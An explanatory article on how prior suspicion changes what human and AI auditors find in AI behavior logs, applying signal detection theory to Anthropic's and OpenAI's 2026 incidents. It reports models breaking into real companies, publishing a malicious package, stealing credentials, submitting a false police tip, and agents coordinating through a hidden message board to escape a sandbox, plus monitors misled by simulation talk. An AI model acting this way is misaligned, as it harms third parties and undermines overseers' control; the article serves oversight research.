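# How prior suspicion changes what human and AI auditors find in AI behavior logs

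## What a prior suspicion can change in a log review

In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched stored records of its models' test runs and found four incidents in which a model had broken into real organizations' computer systems. The oldest was from January, and Anthropic had not noticed any of them at the time. It described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the fourth in an alignment assessment that September.

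AI developers, and the institutes that test their systems, routinely keep behavior logs. People and other AI models review them for misbehavior, such as cheating on a test or leaving the environment in which a model was supposed to stay. Like radiologists, luggage screeners and tax auditors, these reviewers go through many cases, nearly all of them without problems, and decide which to flag. In all these fields, what reviewers expect to find affects what they report. A reviewer who suspects a particular fault will usually raise more flags than one who suspects nothing, but nobody can tell from the number of flags alone whether that reviewer is searching better or has only become easier to convince.

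### What a transcript holds and who reads it

A transcript is the stored record of one AI run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, lists what it can contain: the instructions and messages the model received, its replies, its tool calls (commands to outside programs such as a web browser or a code interpreter), the results of those calls, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Some transcripts also include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before or between its actions. The transcript of a test often includes the score, so a reader may know whether the model passed before reading what it did.

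The main obstacle to reading logs in full is their length. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reading long runs and describes a trial on one in which an AI agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to sub-agents 79 times. Together they produced about 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading the whole run would take about 650 hours. Some evaluations are much longer, at 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026). Hiring more readers only partly solves this, because the work takes scarce expertise and a reader has to connect events far apart in the record.

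Organizations therefore review in layers. An automated filter first searches for fixed patterns, which takes little compute. An AI monitor then goes through whatever the filter passed on. The monitor is a model or classifier that reads another model's transcript or actions and flags or blocks what looks wrong. People read what is left. Anthropic reports that in one very wide search of this kind, a filter went through about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and sent 9.2 million, just under 2%, to the company's model Claude for a closer look. Some layers also work live. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, Anthropic describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

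People's expectations shape every layer of the review, through which patterns the filter looks for, how the monitor's instructions are worded and what the human readers are told. Even the most alert human reader will never see a transcript that the filter drops. AI monitors may also agree with one another and all be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues write of their own tool that agreement between AI judges is evidence of consistency, and that only a comparison with the truth (usually a human expert's validated judgment) can show that the judges are right. The researchers leave the final verdict to the human reviewer.

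### Open, directed and blinded review

The reader looks for anything unusual in an open review, but in a directed review looks for a kind of fault chosen in advance, usually after an alert or with a hypothesis in mind.

An investigation often moves from open to directed review, as in a worked case from Dubois and colleagues. The team had given AI agents capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string of text, and the scores were unexpectedly low. The researchers read a small number of transcripts to find out why, with no particular fault in mind, and saw that several agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous". The review then became directed, and the team wrote a filter for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The filter caught a few cases but missed others because models phrase refusals in many different ways. The team then replaced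 it with an AI monitor that used written definitions of four degrees of refusal.

A drawback of directed review is that readers searching for break-ins have little reason to write down other oddities. One example, from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), is Claude's use of URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

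Blinding a reviewer means withholding information that could sway their judgment, such as the expected answer. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for language models as long-term personal assistants, two AI reviewers separately read chronological records of what an assistant did, with the model's name, its earlier scores and the outcome labels removed. Human reviewers then examined all 144 records of the main study. The blinding was incomplete because the records still included the assistant's own text, which may describe results. Less strict arrangements are common. The human graders who checked the AI scanners of Mohl and colleagues on the final test set could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have pulled their grades toward those verdicts. Dubois and colleagues advise that graders should ideally know neither the scanner's output nor the result the researcher hopes for.

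An auditor can be blind to the answer and still suspect that something is wrong. The reviewers in *OptionWorld* did not know how each record had scored, but they knew exactly which kinds of evidence to look for. An auditor told only that some models in a batch have a planted fault is also blind to the answer but suspicious. By contrast, an engineer who opens a transcript to find out why a run cost so much does not suspect a fault. Experiments on inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something visible and unexpected, test people in the engineer's position. A good result from blinded auditors is not evidence that the engineer would have caught the same fault.

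### Four things that suspicion can change

The simplest effect is on coverage, the share of relevant records that a review opens. A warning about internet access makes reviewers open transcripts they would otherwise have skipped. Comparing the lists of opened files can reveal this effect. If the fault was in a transcript that was never opened in the earlier review, done without the warning, and both reviews did equally well on the transcripts they shared, then coverage explains why only the later review found the fault. There is no need to assume that the later reviewers read more carefully.

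Once a reviewer opens a record, suspicion can direct their attention within it. A reviewer looking for network access stops at an IP address deep in the tool output that another reviewer scrolls past. When suspicion has this effect, reviewers catch more faults of the kind named in the briefing without raising more false alarms. They catch no more faults of other kinds and may catch fewer. An organizer can test for this by placing known faults (seeded cases) among ordinary records and measuring how often reviewers catch them, provided that some of these faults are of a kind the briefing didn't mention.

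Suspicion can also lower the criterion, the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before raising a flag. In this case, both readers saw the IP address, but one dismissed it as part of the exercise and the other reported it. A lower criterion produces more flags on both faulty and sound records, so any test of it must include sound records. If a study uses only faulty transcripts, a reviewer who flags records on little evidence will appear to be excellent.

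A reader who did not flag the address may have overlooked it, or may have seen it and let it go. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found a way to separate these cases. They added trials with nothing unexpected to notice, which gave them a false-alarm rate, and they asked people who denied noticing anything which side the extra line had appeared on. In one experiment 63.6% of these people chose correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and in later experiments with empty trials people were cautious about saying yes. So part of what looks like failed attention is probably reluctance to report. The same method would work on a log reviewer who has just passed a faulty transcript, by asking which of two servers the model had contacted. Attention and the criterion for reporting can also be separated when people receive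 a cue about where to look, according to the title of *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable*.

Finally, a suspicious reviewer may put in more time or effort, such as reading to the end instead of skimming, or checking whether a server really exists. For an AI monitor, effort is how much text it reads and how much reasoning it writes. Extra effort can raise detections without raising false alarms, so it looks the same as better attention on those two measures. But effort should help with every kind of fault, including kinds that nobody named, and its advantage should shrink when the organizers fix the time per record. Long hours also affect the results, since people detect less the longer they keep watch. *Beyond detection rate* analyzes that decline with signal detection theory, the standard tool for separating how well someone discriminates from how readily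 they say yes.

### Signal detection theory

Engineers developed signal detection theory for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) recommends it for all kinds of yes-or-no diagnoses, from breast cancer to cracks in airplane wings.

Suppose a single number represents how much evidence of a fault the reviewer sees in a transcript. The values for sound transcripts and for faulty ones each form a bell curve. Faulty transcripts tend to have higher values, but the curves overlap because a sound run may contain an alarming command and a faulty one may look routine. The reviewer picks a cutoff and flags every transcript above it. The hit rate H is the share of faulty transcripts that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound ones.

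To get from these rates to the reviewer's underlying performance, one converts each into a distance on the bell curve. The function z does this: it gives the number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve that corresponds to a proportion. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(1%) is about −2.33. If the two curves have the same width, then, in the form that Nartker and colleagues use,

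d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is zero for a reviewer who cannot tell faulty from sound at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A reviewer is strict if c is positive and lenient if it is negative.

Moving the cutoff changes H and F together. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might detect 80% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 20% of women without cancer. Lowering the cutoff to 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%, with no change in the radiologist's ability to read a mammogram.

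Where should the cutoff be? It depends on how common faults are and how much each kind of error costs. Let α be the base rate, the share of all records that really contain a fault. Let M be the cost of missing a fault and A the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the correct decision. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, write out the expected value of any cutoff as the sum of the four possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Lowering the cutoff a little brings in a few more faulty records, worth M each, and a few more sound ones, at a price of A each. This pays until the two effects balance. At that point the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the sound curve equals

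β = [(1 − α)/α] × [A/M]

For two bell curves of equal width, that ratio of heights is e raised to the power c × d′, so the best criterion is

c* = ln(β)/d′

When the two errors are equally bad, this reduces to the logarithm of the odds against a fault, divided by d′, which is the formula in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024).

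A prior suspicion is a higher estimate of α, which lowers the odds against a fault and therefore lowers β and c*. A reviewer who has good reason to expect more faults is therefore right to flag on weaker evidence. But the formula for d′ doesn't include α, so the two bell curves stay where they were and only the reviewer's cutoff moves. Because c* is divided by d′, the same change in the odds should move a weak reviewer's criterion further than a strong one's. A weak reviewer gets less information from the transcript and has to rely more on what they knew beforehand.

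This describes what a reviewer should do given a goal. Maniscalco and colleagues argue that a criterion is optimal only for a stated purpose, such as maximizing the number of correct answers or the total reward. In practice, people don't always adjust their criterion optimally. Base rates do influence them. In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, people identifying blurred letters became biased when consonants were four times as common as vowels, or the reverse. Payoffs have less effect, and Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adapt their criterion to them. So a warning may not move a log reviewer's criterion by the right amount.

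### One million transcripts

In this example, 100 of one million transcripts are faulty. A neutral reviewer has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A suspicious reviewer has the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.33) but a lower criterion, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5%. The suspicious reviewer's z(H) is therefore 2.33 − 1.64, or about 0.68, which gives a hit rate of about 75%. The table also includes a reviewer who reaches the same hit rate through better sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are faulty.

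| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Faults found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 50 | about 10,000 | 0.50% |
| Suspicious, same sensitivity | 75% | 5% | 2.33 | 0.48 | 75 | about 50,000 | 0.15% |
| More sensitive | 75% | 1% | 3.00 | 0.83 | 75 | about 10,000 | 0.74% |

The suspicious reviewer finds 25 more faults and raises about 40,000 more false alarms, or 1,600 for each additional fault. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 8,300 hours instead of 1,700. The more sensitive reviewer finds the same number of extra faults without those extra false alarms. A comparison based only on the number of faults found would show no difference between these two reviewers.

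Precision is poor in every row because faulty transcripts are so rare. There are 9,999 sound transcripts for each faulty one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of the sound ones produces about 100 false alarms per faulty transcript. Layers of review help because they raise the base rate. Among the transcripts the neutral reviewer flags, one in 200 is faulty, compared with one in 10,000 at the start, so the next reader is justified in being correspondingly more suspicious.

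Whether the 40,000 false alarms are justified depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 100 faults in a million, the neutral reviewer's criterion is best if a miss is about 670 times as bad, and the suspicious reviewer's is best if it is about 3,300 times as bad. Either ratio is defensible when a miss means overlooking a break-in at a real company and a false alarm takes up ten minutes of somebody's time. Trying to be right as often as possible would be absurd here, because a reviewer with that goal would set the criterion at about 4 and be correct 99.99% of the time, but would flag practically nothing and probably find none of the 100 faults.

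If a missed fault still counts as 670 times as bad as a false alarm, then to justify the lower criterion the reviewer would have to believe that about 490 of the million transcripts are faulty. If that belief is true, the suspicious reviewer finds about 370 faults, with a precision of 0.73%. If there are only 100 faults, precision is 0.15%, as in the table. The reviewer flags about 50,000 transcripts in either case, so the number of flags doesn't confirm the suspicion. The reviewer learns whether it was justified only after somebody has checked a good number of the flagged transcripts.

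The results are quite different when suspicion changes which transcripts are read. Suppose an alert points to 10,000 of the million transcripts, and these contain 80 of the 100 faults. The neutral reviewer, with sensitivity and criterion unchanged, reads only those transcripts and finds 40 faults with about 100 false alarms, a precision of nearly 29%. That is ten fewer faults than the reviewer would find by reading everything, but it takes a hundredth of the reading. The other 20 faults go unread, and if the alert was misleading, most of the 100 faults do.

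Measurements of real AI scanners suggest that the neutral reviewer's 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic. Mohl and colleagues built scanners that look for flaws in AI benchmarks, a reading task similar to looking for misbehavior, and compared them with human graders. For one flaw, a test environment that gives away the answer, a scanner running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. The same scanner on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 42% and 5%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.4 for Sonnet 4.6, with criteria of about 0.2 and 0.9. The two models therefore discriminated about equally well, and their hit rates differed mainly because Sonnet 4.6 required more evidence before flagging a transcript. For another flaw, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, GPT-5.4 discriminated better, with a d′ of roughly 2.6 compared with 1.4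 for Sonnet 4.6. These estimates are quite uncertain because the human graders checked only 333 transcripts for the first flaw and 79 for the second. Both models were mid-tier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Estimates like these are hard to obtain for rare faults. Mohl and colleagues suggest that a usable estimate of a hit rate needs around 100 confirmed faults. If one transcript in ten is faulty, that means screening about 1,000 by hand, and if one in 10,000 is faulty, it means screening a million. Planting faults in the logs is more practical. Mohl and colleagues planted violations to develop their scanners, though they left them out of the performance figures. A hit rate measured on planted faults holds for faults that resemble them, and planted faults may well be easier to spot than natural ones. Reviewers also need to read a sample of the transcripts nobody flagged, as Dubois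 and colleagues advise, because missed faults otherwise go unnoticed.

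## Anthropic's searches of its old transcripts, July to October 2026

Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that before July it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases live, but had generally run automated reviews on at most a sample of transcripts afterwards. A series of searches that summer found seven runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The oldest had been in storage for about seven months.

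| When | What set it off | What it looked for | Records covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 23–24 | OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 | Internet access from test environments that should have been sealed | 141,006 evaluation runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | Collecting transcripts for an outside investigator | The same | A set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
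| August | The July incidents | Escapes from isolated test environments, and errors in their setup | Recent internal evaluations of unreleased models | Setup errors that models had made use of, but no break-in outside |
| August–September | The fourth incident | Signs of internet access | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents and nothing as severe |

### The July search

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This led Anthropic to suspect that Claude might also have reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, and two days later it began to search its own records. Within the day the reviewers found transcripts that pointed to such access, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.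 By July 24 the reviewers had identified all three incidents. Anthropic reported on July 30 that neither it nor Irregular, the partner that had built the exercises, had known about the open connection. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

All three incidents happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left Claude connected to the internet, although the prompt said it was in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used credentials collected this way to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's web application and stopped when it concluded that the company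 was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At ten minutes per transcript, a person picking transcripts at random would read for nearly 4,000 hours, on average, before finding one. The incidents were easy to recognize once a transcript was open. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. It reached the internet at about action 30, settled on the package plan by about action 70 and pursued it to the end, so a person who started reading at almost any point would have seen the incident under way.

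OpenAI's case showed Anthropic what kind of fault to look for, but not where to find it. The case had happened during CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can find software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic audited its own runs of CyberGym and a similar benchmark with particular care. All three incidents were in the exercises from Irregular, so if the company had searched only CyberGym, it would have missed them and been wrongly reassured.

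### The transcripts that the July search missed

Anthropic issued a correction on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides what to look at next, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed a set of transcripts from evaluations in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A scan of the set turned up the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January.

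This incident fitted the July hypothesis. As in the other three, the exercise came from Irregular, the prompt said there was no internet access, and the connection was open. The July search missed it because Anthropic scanned only the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online. The July report also dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months too late.

The missing set came up during the largely clerical task of compiling records for an outside investigator, not because of any new suspicion. Someone compiling records has to account for everything that exists, while someone searching for break-ins follows leads and may stop when they run out. That could be why the compilation turned up what the search had missed, though Anthropic says only that the set was found during the compilation.

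### 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search about 3,400-fold, to 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which had published the July report, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, logs of sub-agents, and records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. According to Anthropic, this review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

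If all seven faulty runs passed the first filter, it raised the base rate about fiftyfold, from one in 69 million to one in 1.3 million. If Claude then wrongly flagged only 0.1% of what it read, a far lower rate than that of Mohl and colleagues' scanners on one flaw, it would still have raised about 9,200 false alarms to find those seven runs. Either the second stage applied a very strict criterion, or a person or further automated step had to check a great many flags.

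The wide search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, because they served as a kind of seeded case. But there were only four, and a search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four were also very similar, involving the same partner and the same misconfiguration, and the people who designed the wide search already knew about them. Statisticians can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many incidents both missed, but the simplest method requires the searches to be independent, and these were not.

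The negative result is narrower than the figure of 481 million suggests. Claude saw only transcripts with a public IP address, a web address or a similar sign of internet access, so the search could not find a model that cheated on a test or sabotaged its work without going online. Anthropic also reported only on cases as severe as the four it already had, so the search could have found any number of milder ones.

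### Faults outside the hypothesis

One serious case had already fallen outside the July hypothesis. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of one of its cybersecurity tests, to the detriment of real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. A search for environments that should have been sealed but were not would miss a case like this, however carefully the reviewers read, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

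On October 9, Anthropic published examples of unintended actions from evaluations and internal use of Claude. Besides using URL shorteners, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged these actions much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effects on the world. It had promised in September to publish regularly on model behavior, and it presented these cases as observations that no single alert had prompted. Examples gathered this way can show that a fault occurs but not how often.

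In one of these cases, Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved homicides, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 81 days after the tip.

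Most of that delay seems to have been in detection. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic learned of the tip only after more than two months. That would be after September 18, and after the company had announced the result of its wide search. The July search could not have caught the tip because it covered only cybersecurity evaluations. It is less clear whether the wide search included the run. If it did, the web addresses in the transcript would have sent it to Claude for review, but they would have looked ordinary because the task was to use live web pages. Nobody's system had been broken into, and a false tip is unlikely to have counted as equally severe. So the run could have gone through every stage of the search, each working as intended, and still not have appeared in the result.

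Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. That change prevents a whole class of harm without anyone having to predict the next fault.

### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic attributed the three incidents more to a "harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. By Anthropic's account, the models had been told there was no internet access, so they assumed the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise. Anthropic did criticize how far Mythos 5 had gone, and it noted that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a company after recognizing that it was real. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three,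 had stopped on its own.

The reviewers' question probably encouraged this reading. They had asked whether test environments had let Claude onto the internet, and a yes would point to a fault in the environments. The verdict also appears in a list of differences from OpenAI's case, and that comparison makes Claude's case look like a configuration error, because OpenAI's models had used an unknown vulnerability to get out, while Claude had used a connection that was already open.

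By August 31 the company had added two alignment problems to the operational one, and it listed several questions it had not yet answered. In September it withdrew its July interpretation and described the problems as biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified what the models were doing) and recklessness (a readiness to do harm in order to finish a task). It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

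The new evidence came from experiments, mostly on the Mythos 5 run, using the same transcripts as before. The July report had already quoted the most incriminating passage, Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

One experiment tested whether the model could have recognized that its evidence was real. The researchers showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the run itself, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the model during the run. But the model had described the result as part of the simulation in 72% of the original cases, and in only 27% did it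 not say either way. Even if all of those cases counted as real, the total would be 28%, still far below 79%. The experiment shows the effect of prior expectation on a reader, because the same model judged the same evidence differently depending on what came before it.

The researchers also stopped the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the package plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, a step that shortens the model's working record to make room. This suggests that the accumulated record had been sustaining the model's belief that its actions would not affect real systems. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers when asked in the ordinary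 way, and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

The most telling experiment tested the July explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it took the internet for a simulation. If so, clearer signs of reality should have made it attack less. The researchers added such signs to the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue from there many times. The share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Adding signs of a simulation also made no significant difference to its actions. So, at least over the range of evidence in this experiment, what the model said about its situation had little to do with what it did next. Its beliefs still had some effect, since it did stand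 down when the evidence left no room for doubt.

Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it, which fits the July account that the model had misunderstood the scope of its task. Anthropic still called it reckless because it almost never questioned its assumption that a real company was a legitimate target. The research model looked worse than it had in July. Its decision to stop the attack had been the one encouraging sign in the first report, but when the researchers reran parts of its transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the decision may have been luck.

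The September reading has three weaknesses. The researchers already had a hypothesis, since Anthropic had named motivated reasoning before the analysis was complete. They also relied heavily on AI graders and could not check every judgment by hand. And a model that continues from the middle of a harmful transcript may partly be following the pattern of its earlier actions. Anthropic places most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both. The experiment with edited evidence is such a comparison, and its result could have supported the July reading but did not, so the September reading is better supported for Mythos 5. Whether the internet connection should have been open is a separate question, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments.

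The reason the first reading went wrong is less clear. Anthropic blames haste, and it published the report only six days after identifying the incidents. Another possible cause is the way the search was framed. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its models' system cards. In one, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing during a business test after calling the practice unethical. So the company already knew about this kind of behavior but still did not classify the incidents that way in July. A slower review with the same framing might have made the same mistake, or the extra weeks alone might have been enough to prevent it.

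Both readings come from Anthropic, whose own models and tests are in question. Under its agreement with METR, METR is to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to other transcripts and to staff, for an initial eight weeks from September. Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access to internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). As of early December, METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents. Two of its other publications this autumn cover different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's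 research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What OpenAI's warning changed

Six faulty runs had gone unnoticed at Anthropic for up to three months, and reviewers found them all in two days of reading after a warning from OpenAI made them suspicious. The warning may have made the reviewers more attentive, but it also changed several other things. Anthropic went from reviewing samples to scanning every run that its search could identify. It put far more effort into the work and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations, which somewhat hindered its own testing. The reviewers also had a precise question, whether Claude had reached the internet, which often leaves a visible trace. Nobody gave the same transcripts to reviewers who had not heard the warning, so the effect of greater attention cannot be separated from the effects of these other changes.

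The limited evidence favors coverage as the explanation. The break-ins fill large parts of very long transcripts, and the reviewers recognized them within a day of starting. The January incident comes closest to a controlled comparison. Anthropic had the same suspicion in July and August and was looking for the same kind of fault, but it missed the incident while the transcript was outside the search and found it after scanning that transcript. The comparison isn't perfect, because the August scan covered a smaller set and may have been more thorough.

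Attention would be a serious explanation if one of the seven runs had been in the samples that Anthropic reviewed before July and had passed. That is possible, because a reviewer can read a record and still misjudge it. When Anthropic later replayed the incidents to a new type of AI monitor, the monitor judged that no real harm was taking place because Mythos 5 had talked about a simulation. We also can't estimate d′ or the criterion from the searches, because Anthropic published the number of incidents but not the number of false alarms. The 9.2 million transcripts in the wide search don't provide that number, because the filter only picked out records with signs of internet access, and most of those were probably innocent.

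Clearer evidence about the criterion comes from another part of the company. In its August account of how it checks its training environments, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Wider coverage would not have helped, because the monitors had already found them. By that spring, reward hacks (ways to earn the reward without doing the task) and setup errors were coming in faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company has since tightened the rules for dismissing a flag.

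## OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI staff also set aside correct warnings, and AI agents the company was testing went on to break into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, 2026. Staff had already come across unauthorized activity by agents three times, first in late May, but the tests had continued with only a short break.

In July the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox (an isolated environment without internet access) to contain them. The agents could still reach an internal server that they used to install software packages. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on this server, although each was supposed to work alone. By the end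 of May, some were using it to get onto the internet. The table is based on OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said | No known action |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open connections on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and a way through the network | Activity that belonged to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
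| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the package server. Responders found an administrator-level compromise behind it | A security fault in the package server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No further sign of trouble that OpenAI has reported | The repair had worked | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | No alert that OpenAI has reported, while its agents broke into Hugging Face | – | – |
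| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it | An attack on a supplier | Contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity around the package server. Responders traced it to ExploitGym | Unexpected model behavior, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began to stop ExploitGym runs within six hours |
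| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service | The two companies were investigating the same incident | Informed Hugging Face, and went public the next day |

### The June alert

The on-call staff who responded on June 27 traced the port sweep to the right evaluation and recognized the message board. Their mistake was in then judging what the activity meant, so opening more records would not have helped. OpenAI has not published the reasons for their judgment. The link to ExploitGym probably reassured them, because agents in a hacking test naturally do things that look like hacking.

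That explanation accounts for the port sweep much better than for the message board. Suppose that half of well-behaved ExploitGym runs produce a port sweep, as do nine in ten out-of-control runs. A port sweep then multiplies the odds of a real problem by only 1.8. Contact between agents that should be isolated is much less expected in a well-behaved run. If it appears in one well-behaved run in 1,000 and in half of out-of-control runs, it multiplies the odds by 500. A responder who started at 1% would be at about 2% after seeing the port sweep and about 90% after also seeing the message board. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent, but they illustrate how a good explanation for an alert can lead people to discount much stronger evidence they found while investigating it.

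### A faulty server or coordinating agents

OpenAI reacted much more strongly on July 5. Responders found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized repositories and changed settings on the package server. If the problem is a security fault in a server, the next questions are which weakness the intruder used, which credentials are now unsafe and whether the repair holds. OpenAI's staff dealt with these questions quickly, taking the server offline the same day, getting a rebuilt one running that night and reporting the weakness to the manufacturer on July 6.

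A reader who sees agents coordinating in the same logs has other things to find out, including what the messages were about, which runs they came from, and which models trained while the board was open and might have learned to look for one. That reader would want to stop every run of those models, since closing one channel doesn't remove any tendency to search for another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, describes the loss of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild.

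Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server went online, and later on July 8 they had a new message board. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier board and internet route were available. When the repair removed the route, the model kept what it had learned.

OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. It doesn't show who made them or whether anyone noticed at the time. If agents made them, someone checking the repair would have taken the failures as a sign that it worked, while someone worried about the agents would have noticed that they were still trying.

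The first explanation, a serious weakness in the server, was true. The responders found the weakness, and all their evidence fitted that explanation, so it was easy to stop there. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI eventually concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Suspicion of an intruder may have drawn the responders' attention away from the messages, but nobody tested this by giving the logs to a second group with a different briefing. It is also unclear how visible the messages were. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for communication. OpenAI has not said whether the unauthorized repositories from July 5 also held messages.

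### Why the knowledge did not spread

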